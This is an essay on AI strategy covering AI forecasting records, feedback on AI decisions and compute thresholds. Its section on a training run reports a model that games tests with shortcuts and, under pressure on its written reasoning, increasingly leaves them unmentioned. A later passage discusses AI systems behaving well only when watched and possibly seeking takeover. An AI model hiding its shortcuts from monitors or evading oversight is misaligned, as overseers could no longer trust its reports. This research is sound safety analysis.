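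The equal weights helped to end the dispute, but the ratings had already narrowed the choice to eight bullets. Every other bullet was worse overall than some alternative, so any weighting would have picked one of the eight. Experts could rate the bullets because ballistics had its own tests and measurements. A foundation could score proposals for new AI laboratories in the same way, and its staff would at least treat similar proposals alike. But if they were wrong about whether an important quality counted for or against a proposal, they would repeat the mistake every time, and would need results from past grants to discover it.

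## How well people have forecast AI

A bank can test a lending rule on its old loans, but AI strategists have no large record of past grants or AI laws on which to test their rules. The closest substitute is the many dated predictions people have made about AI, which others can check. However, a good forecaster may not be good at deciding what to do.

### When machines would match people

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human thinking. They expected the predictions to be poor. When they checked the task against Shanteau's table of conditions for expertise, only one condition clearly favoured the forecasters, namely that people expect some errors. Most AI experts would never get any feedback on their predictions.

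Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have often been fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. The arrival date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The two researchers concluded that expertise added nothing.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, such as by relying on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. It did not record whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups, so Armstrong and Sotala had partly compared people with themselves. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

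| | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ a good deal, but this doesn't show which group was more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon.

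Armstrong and Sotala's other main finding, that experts disagree widely, does not depend on the column. If experts disagree by fifty years, most of them must be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that recent predictions looked much like old ones that had failed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared how many years ahead the predictions were. "Twenty years from now" was wrong in 1960, but in 2010 it meant 2030, and someone who repeats it every decade will eventually be right after many failures.

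People still often predict that advanced AI is 20 to 25 years away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, 24 years away. The median superforecaster, someone who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, expected it in 2047, 21 years away.

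### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts for the next few years are easier to check. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers offered participants money for persuading each other, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

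Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
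| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who failed to expect that would have been wrong about all of them. The errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

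Others had also underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU. He recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that the true scores after the first year were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. He and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

The tournament's participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they did not underestimate every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

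Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy further. But individual participants did not beat the two simple rules of expecting no change or expecting the current trend to continue. The median forecast showed only weak signs of beating the first rule and did not beat the second. The institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which suit such rules.

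The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. If the people who did best on the short-run questions had mostly taken one side, that would have been some reason to trust that side. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

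This does not prove that the two are unrelated. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and it hides real connections:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in scores that is not luck)

If half of the differences between people's scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. The tournament therefore gives no good reason to prefer either side's view of extinction, though more results might.

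### "No change" on questions about AI

The rule of expecting no change cannot have done well on the AI results in the table. No AI had reached gold level at the olympiad by 2022, so the rule implied a 0% chance, which is worse than a forecast of 2.3%. The rule did much better on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. They captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The rule's good overall result combined successes like this with failures on AI.

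A later survey makes it possible to test the rule on AI alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades the answers of 421 people who forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most came to the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public. These are some of the results:

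| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

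On the four tests, a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the median forecast. It also did far worse than the median forecast on revenue. But on public concern, it was wrong by less than 0.2 points, while the median forecast was wrong by almost 1.4. Anyone who concluded from the tests that "no change" is a bad rule for AI would have been misled about how voters would react to it. An advocate planning a campaign for an AI law needs to know both how fast AI is improving and how much voters care.

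The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. After some people had already answered, OpenAI announced o3, a model that greatly raised the best score. The median answer was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Forecasters were also too sure about revenue. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data on them.

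### Which trend to continue

Continuing the trend is a better rule for AI than expecting no change. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench partly because some of them did not extend the existing trend. But for revenue, even continuing the trend gave too low a forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year when 2025 began. Many forecasters expected this to double or triple, to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

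The rule "continue the trend" can also give different forecasts from the same data. If a quantity has gone from 1 to 2 to 4, adding the latest increase again gives 6, while doubling gives 8. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI's abilities and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of models trained to reason at length. A forecaster who had extended a straight line through the older data would have guessed too low, but assuming that progress will keep speeding up may lead to guesses that are too high if reasoning models turn out to be a single large step.

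In 2026, AI nearly reached one year-end forecast within weeks. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast it for the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had come in under three weeks.

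The panel has also come to expect a larger impact from AI. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A single rise may only be a reasonable response to news. If the panel keeps revising upwards, its earlier forecasts were probably too low, because people who have taken everything they know into account should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

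AI does not always move faster than people predict. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions, includes several that were too bold. For example, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review grades as mostly false. Doubling every forecast to correct for the tournament's mistake would have worked well for revenue but badly for Musk's prediction.

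Even when a trend forecast seems accurate, people may disagree about whether it came true. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended a trend to estimate when AI systems would forecast as well as superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they had probably reached that level, slightly earlier than the trend implied. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from superforecasters who worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result. But its objection affects how to grade the forecast, because if superforecasters are more accurate when they work together, AI may have reached their level later than July 2026, or not yet.

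### Tests that stop being useful

*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every puzzle in the reasoning test of the same name, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched that month, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize verified the 100% result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

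A test measures progress best when scores are in the middle. In a simple model that test designers use,

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

where *x* is the gap between a model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. If *x* rises by 1, a score of 50% becomes 73%. But a score of 1% becomes only 2.7%, and a score of 99% becomes 99.6%. Large improvements can therefore go unnoticed when a test is much too hard or much too easy. The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 gave little idea of how close the models were to solving it, and a score of 100% leaves no room to show further progress.

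This limits what a forecaster can learn. If she predicted in March what the best score would be in November, she got one result, and by then scores had little room left to rise. She can apply a general lesson to the next test, for example that scores may rise quickly once they leave the bottom, but what she learned about these particular puzzles is of little further use. The measured accuracy of her forecast would also have depended on which set-up the question specified, since the same model's two scores were 30 points apart. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey was never off by that many points on a test scored in per cent.

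Tests can become uninformative before any model reaches 100%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year the forecasters were predicting, so the first and last scores do not measure quite the same thing. In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct answers, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

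The same problem affects simple rules based on a test score. Suppose a laboratory had decided in March to take extra precautions with any model that scored over 50% on ARC-AGI-3. The rule would have applied to none of the leading models then, but by November it would have applied to both GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. After that, it might have applied to every new leading model, and the laboratory would have needed another way to decide which ones were more dangerous.

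### Why a good forecaster may not decide well

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low numbers pointed to the one solution in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

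1 − *e*^(−*t*/25)

This gives about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' answers for those years were therefore close to what someone who knew nothing about AI could have calculated.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepted the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. Someone would therefore have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025.

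In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as an example of a problem whose solution date would be very hard to predict. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

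The Clay Institute's waiting period will last until at least late 2028, so the answer to the 2027 question will be no. On the squared-error score that Tetlock and colleagues used, where lower is better, Mayland's 2% forecast will get 0.0004 and the median expert's will get 0.01. If the question had been whether anyone would find a proof with AI by the same deadline, those forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81. Mayland was right to answer the question he was asked, and his forecast of 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's. But a university planning the future of its mathematics department would have wanted to know when AI could produce such a proof, and it could not have learned that from his 2% forecast.

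Bold forecasts, by contrast, can score poorly and still be useful. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast scored 0.36. But anyone who took it seriously would have been better prepared for what happened less than 11 months later.

Forecasting tournament questions have to be clear enough to score. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that such well-defined questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. Decision-makers must first work out which questions matter, a skill that tournaments do not test.

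A decision also depends on what would happen under each option, which an ordinary forecast leaves out. Suppose an AI bill has an even chance of passing. One forecaster thinks a serious accident has a 20% chance if the bill passes and a 40% chance if it fails. Another thinks the reverse, perhaps because she expects the bill to push development into less careful countries. Both forecast the same overall chance of an accident:

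0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

They will get the same score whatever happens, but one would support the bill and the other would oppose it. A tournament could ask each person for two forecasts, one for if the bill passes and one for if it fails. But only one of the two will ever get a score, much as an employer never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have done.

This may be one reason forecasting records have not settled arguments about strategy. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted AI test scores about as well as those who expected this later. The two groups could agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about their consequences.

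The right decision depends on the costs of being wrong, so a poor forecast is sometimes good enough. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from medium to high. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Suppose a company could prepare for such a change for £1 million, and would lose £10 million if the change came and it had not prepared. Preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so a forecast of 30% leads to the same decision as a forecast of 90%. But for the olympiad, the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% were both far too low, and a company with the same costs that relied on either group would not have prepared.

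## Which AI strategy decisions return usable feedback

A laboratory that releases a chatbot with an obvious fault will hear about it from users within hours. Someone who campaigns for an AI law may wait years for it to take effect, and may never find out whether it prevented anything. Both are AI strategy decisions, but only the first gives feedback that is easy to learn from.

### Six kinds of decision

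How much people can learn from a decision depends on how often they make similar ones, how long the results take, whether anyone can tell that the decision caused them, and whether the setting changes before they arrive. These are rough answers for six kinds of decision:

| Decision | How often it recurs | How long results take | Can anyone trace them to the decision? | Does the setting change first? |
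|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Several times a year at a large laboratory | Hours to weeks for faults, years for effects on society | Usually for faults, seldom for effects on society | Rarely for faults, usually for effects on society |
| Setting a test threshold | With each new test or generation of models | Weeks to see which models cross it, years to see whether it was in the right place | Seldom, because nobody sees what a withheld model would have done | Often |
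| Making a grant | Dozens of times a year at a large foundation | One to three years for the work, longer for its effects | Partly for the work, seldom for its effects | Often |
| Publishing research | Many times a year in a research group | Days to months for errors, years for effects | Usually for errors, seldom for effects | Rarely for errors, often for effects |
| Backing a law | A few times in a career | Months to years before it applies, longer for its effects | Seldom | Usually |
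| Founding a laboratory | Once or twice in a lifetime | Years | For commercial success, but seldom for safety | Almost always |

Most of these decisions have an early result that is easy to see and a later one that is usually why the decision matters. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released a successor only seven weeks later. People who decide whether to release a model soon face the same kind of decision again, and they can learn which faults their tests tend to miss. They learn much less about whether a release has pushed rival companies to hurry.

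Other researchers may find a mistake in a new method within days of publication, but they can take far longer to agree on whether publishing it was a good idea. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Developers now use descendants of this method to make chatbots helpful, but AI safety researchers still disagree about whether it has made advanced AI safer or has mainly made problems harder to see.

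A founder gets plenty of feedback on whether her laboratory attracts customers and investors. If she founded it to make the whole industry more careful, this feedback doesn't measure whether she is achieving that, and commercial success may make her overconfident in her judgement about safety. The financial analysts Kahneman and Klein describe have the same problem when they are good at judging companies and assume they can judge share prices too.

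Unlike the employer who never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done, a foundation can look up what became of the projects it turned down. If most of them found other funding and did well, the foundation's choices made less difference than its list of successful grants suggests. The comparison is imperfect, because a rejected project may have failed only because it lacked money.

The setting for a law can change before the law is passed. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the European Union's main AI law, reports that the European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The Parliament and the national governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They published the law in July 2024 and amended it in May 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Its last rules for high-risk systems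 will apply in August 2028. A person who backed the proposal in 2021 will therefore have waited seven years to see the whole law in force, and it will include rules that were not in the proposal.

Some laws take effect much sooner. California's governor signed a law on advanced AI models on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KPMG. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Comparing states can help researchers work out what a law does, but AI companies tend to sell the same models everywhere. If California's law makes a company more careful, people in Texas will benefit too, and a comparison of the two states will show no effect.

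### How many results arrive in time

A simple model shows how repetition and delay work together. Suppose the setting changes at random, on average once every *M* years, and each change makes earlier decisions a poor guide to new ones. If a result takes *L* years to arrive, the chance that the setting is still the same by then is

*e*^(−*L*/*M*)

Here are some illustrative figures with a change every two years:

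| | Decisions a year | Wait for results | Chance the setting is the same | Usable results a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in a released model | 6 | 2 weeks | 98% | 5.9 |
| Work done with a grant | 40 | 3 years | 22% | 8.9 |
| Effects of a law | 0.5 | 5 years | 8% | 0.04 |

The foundation waits about 80 times as long as the laboratory for each result, but it makes so many grants that it gets more usable results. The advocate gets one about every 24 years. These figures overstate how much usable feedback the foundation and the advocate get, because they assume that someone can tell what caused each result.

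At nine usable results a year, the foundation would need about 17 years to collect the 150 that Dawes thought necessary for a regression on ten qualities, and most of them would be out of date by then. But ten cases are usually enough to show whether a cue is a good or bad sign, so the foundation could hope to learn within a year or two whether, for example, previous experience counts for or against an applicant. It could use that feedback to improve a simple rule.

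### Computing power as a cue

Some AI laws apply a simple rule based on a single cue, the amount of computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer can show otherwise. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in 2023, but a new president revoked it less than 15 months later. California's law also uses 10²⁶.

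Such a rule is attractive because it spares small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds often exempt some organisations from burdensome requirements so that they can keep innovating. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure. Nvidia's H100 chips already count the operations they perform, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, although the counters were built to find faults and would be weak protection against a developer who wanted to cheat. Nobody can measure a model's danger as directly. The California report warns that thresholds inevitably focus on what people can measure, even when they can't fully measure the risk.

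*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute indicates only roughly what a model can do, which in turn indicates only roughly how much harm the model may cause. If compute has a correlation of 0.7 with ability, ability has a correlation of 0.7 with risk, and compute affects risk only through ability, then the correlation between compute and risk is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

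The cue may also get worse over time. LawAI, a legal research institute, told the California report's working group that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, for example because developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many, and the new model would fall well below the EU's threshold.

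Developers can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more work on each question. That would put it below every threshold mentioned above. None of the threshold rules that Ansari compares imposes duties based on computing power used after training. California's threshold does count any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

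A cue can lose validity because a law relies on it. A developer who knows the legal threshold can try to stay below it, whereas a burning building doesn't change its behaviour when a fire commander learns to read it. Ansari cites earlier research describing four ways to stay below the threshold, including reusing parts of existing models.

The threshold can at the same time fail in the opposite direction, by picking out too many models that aren't dangerous. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Suppose there are 100 models, ten of them dangerous. At first, the threshold picks out 12 models, nine of them dangerous. A few years later it picks out 60, eight of them dangerous. It still catches most of the dangerous models, but the share of dangerous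 models among those it picks out has fallen from 75% to 13%. If every leading model eventually passes the threshold, it will no longer distinguish between them, much as the poverty cue was useless for comparing four cities that all had high poverty.

Regulators will find it easier to notice that a threshold covers harmless models than that it misses dangerous ones. They can count the models above the threshold, and developers who think the rules are too broad will complain. But if regulators examine only the models above the threshold, they will not find the dangerous ones below it, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Testing a random sample of models below the threshold would cost money and burden some developers of harmless models, but regulators would learn whether the threshold still worked without waiting for an accident.

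How much the failing cue matters depends on what the rule is for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that computing power should be used to pick out models for closer examination, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Ansari likewise finds thresholds useful for a first screening. In screening, a false alarm leads to some extra testing. A missed model is more serious, but regulators may have other ways to find it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that computing power is only one of several ways a model can qualify for the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

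The rule's users also have to be able to change it. The office worker's colleague could update his guess about café queues in a moment, but a legal threshold is harder to change. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a figure dating from 2023, and that it had not committed to doing so. One reason for caution is that companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. But when a rule relies on a fast-changing cue, someone needs the power and the duty to revise it, or its assumptions will become outdated.

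### A training run in which the problem seemed to shrink

Feedback can mislead even when it is quick and plentiful. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault it was asked to repair.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, describes a small training run in which training also put pressure on this written reasoning. The run was not part of any model Google sells. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

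If shortcuts increased by as much as the signs of them did, the run looked roughly like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The problem had probably grown, and unmentioned shortcuts had become about four times as common. Someone who judged progress only by the words in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

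Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. They also don't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training may simply have made certain words less likely.

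This was a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, like the case of the doctor who spread typhoid while diagnosing it. In both cases, people's own actions had changed the evidence they were relying on. Google could discover the problem because it could also check the answers themselves and compare the results with those from a run without the pressure. Laboratories can make such comparisons cheaply for small training runs. Advocates can't do the same for a national law, because there is no otherwise identical country without the law to compare with.

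The same caution applies to good news about released models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The companies may well have learned from earlier releases. But a fall in detected cheating is much better evidence if the testers looked at the finished work than if they relied on the model's own account of it, and better still if the developers had not trained the model against the same test.

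### Whether people can learn from mistakes that matter most

Some people think the most important decisions about AI allow no trial and error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), about events that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People usually manage dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, because nobody gets a second chance. He adds that institutions and habits people developed while handling smaller dangers may be unsuitable for existential ones.

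The argument is hard to dispute about the disaster itself, but people may still be able to learn something relevant beforehand. A company that will eventually have to decide whether to trust a very powerful system may first make hundreds of decisions about weaker ones, and may have near misses to study. People disagree about whether those lessons will apply to the more powerful system.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI strategy decisions often won't return usable feedback. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, he argues, people will probably be safe without much special effort, because companies already have reasons to fix faults their customers notice. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on cases where it fails. In one of his examples, a software executive rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on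 her screen. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth fears that training AI on human approval similarly fixes some problems and teaches the system to make the rest look acceptable.

Other problems go unnoticed because nobody knows to look for them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test would not have revealed its harm to people's health. As Wentworth points out, only decades of large-scale use could show that harm, which is how people discovered it.

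Critics reply that he divides the possibilities too sharply into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. A training method may fix many problems and hide a few, and more research may improve the balance. Wentworth accepts that such intermediate cases exist but thinks they are rare. Some simple arithmetic helps to show what they disagree about. If each round of testing and repair removes a particular flaw with probability *p*, the chance that the flaw is still there after *N* rounds is

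(1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 30%, the flaw has a 17% chance of surviving five rounds and a 3% chance of surviving ten. If developers can't see the flaw at all, *p* is zero and extra rounds make no difference. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw is invisible in this way, its overall chance of surviving is 25% after five rounds and about 13% after ten. More rounds help a great deal at first, but getting the chance below 10% requires better ways of detecting flaws.

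Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, explains why *p* might be low. In car safety, crash tests give a good idea of what will happen on the road, and a mistake usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky wishes AI safety were similar, but a capable AI system might behave well only because it has learned when it would be caught. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. A system might also behave well while people are in control and change once it has the chance to take over. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars turned on their emission controls in the laboratory but released up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators could test those cars on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to take over.

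Karnofsky's other two worries are that studying weak systems to learn about strong ones may be like testing a medicine only on mice, and that systems far beyond human ability may be unlike anything people have studied. The comparison with mice is less apt now than when he wrote. He thought the systems of the time were too limited to show basic behaviours such as deceiving people, whereas researchers can now study models that take shortcuts and leave them out of their written reasoning. These models present something closer to the real problem, but studying them does not address his worry about systems far more capable than people.

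The argument for gradual deployment is that it increases *N*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing a series of less powerful systems would let people learn from experience while the stakes were fairly low, and would leave fewer situations in which they had to get things right the first time. It would also give people outside the company time to adjust and pass laws. OpenAI said it might change this approach if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. If companies now keep their strongest models for internal use, the public will learn less from each generation, and the next released model may be a larger step up from the last.

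Gradual deployment works best when each new system resembles the previous one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Developers can influence this to some extent by making smaller improvements between versions, giving a new model to a few users first, and limiting what it can do until they have watched it for a while. Each of these precautions takes time, which developers have less of when they are racing other companies, so whether they can learn as they go depends partly on what their competitors do.

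Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about the time available. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy much more slowly than AI methods improve. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices. If hospitals, courts and power companies adopt AI at a similar pace, mistakes will appear in a few places first, and institutions will have time to respond.

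The evidence since then is mixed. The leading AI companies' revenue grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters had expected. This does not refute the comparison with electricity, because people can start paying for AI long before they reorganise their work around it, but it is a reason not to count on adoption taking several decades. Slow adoption is also not enough if institutions are slower still. The AI Act's standards were due in April 2025, and by October 2026 only one had appeared. This kind of rule depends on regulators being able to notice a problem and act on it before the use of AI has changed.

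Narayanan and Kapoor are also mostly concerned with harm from thousands of organisations using AI badly, where AI's slow spread gives people time to respond. Bostrom and Karnofsky worry about one very capable system inside a laboratory, which could cause harm before any hospital or court had started using it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system could gain that much power so easily, but we can't tell whether they are right from how fast companies adopt AI.

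Someone who is unsure which side is right can sometimes choose a version of a decision that can be corrected later. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it the same day. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, other people will keep their copies. Users may report a fault equally quickly in either case, but the company can do little about it once the weights are public.

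## Learning from rare events, rehearsals and short-term forecasts

People who get little feedback on their own decisions can study near misses, rehearse a crisis, or practise on questions whose answers arrive sooner. A pilot who trains in a flight simulator may get better at landing in the simulator, at landing a real aircraft, or at handling an emergency the simulator never included, and each gain needs its own evidence. For AI strategy, the most valuable gain would be better decisions in cases where the results take years to appear.

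### Samples of one or fewer

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations learn when they have few events to study. They can learn more from a single event by reconstructing it in detail and asking several people to interpret it. They can also simulate experience by studying what nearly happened or imagining what might have. A foundation that has backed only one AI laboratory could ask its staff, the laboratory's founders and a rival what each noticed and when. It could also ask what would have happened if the laboratory's main investor had pulled out.

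Both methods can mislead. March and colleagues point out that an organisation needs its members to agree on what happened and to be right about it, but a vivid story can produce agreement even when it is wrong. A detailed account also contains many circumstances irrelevant to the outcome. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that even investigators who study an accident closely may be unable to separate its causes from coincidences. In *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009), Starbuck concludes that effective learning from rare events is rare, partly because people are unlikely to learn when they think they have nothing to learn.

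Near misses are ambiguous too. If two aircraft almost collide, one controller may conclude that the system nearly failed and another that it worked. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Those who knew about near misses also made riskier choices than those who did not.

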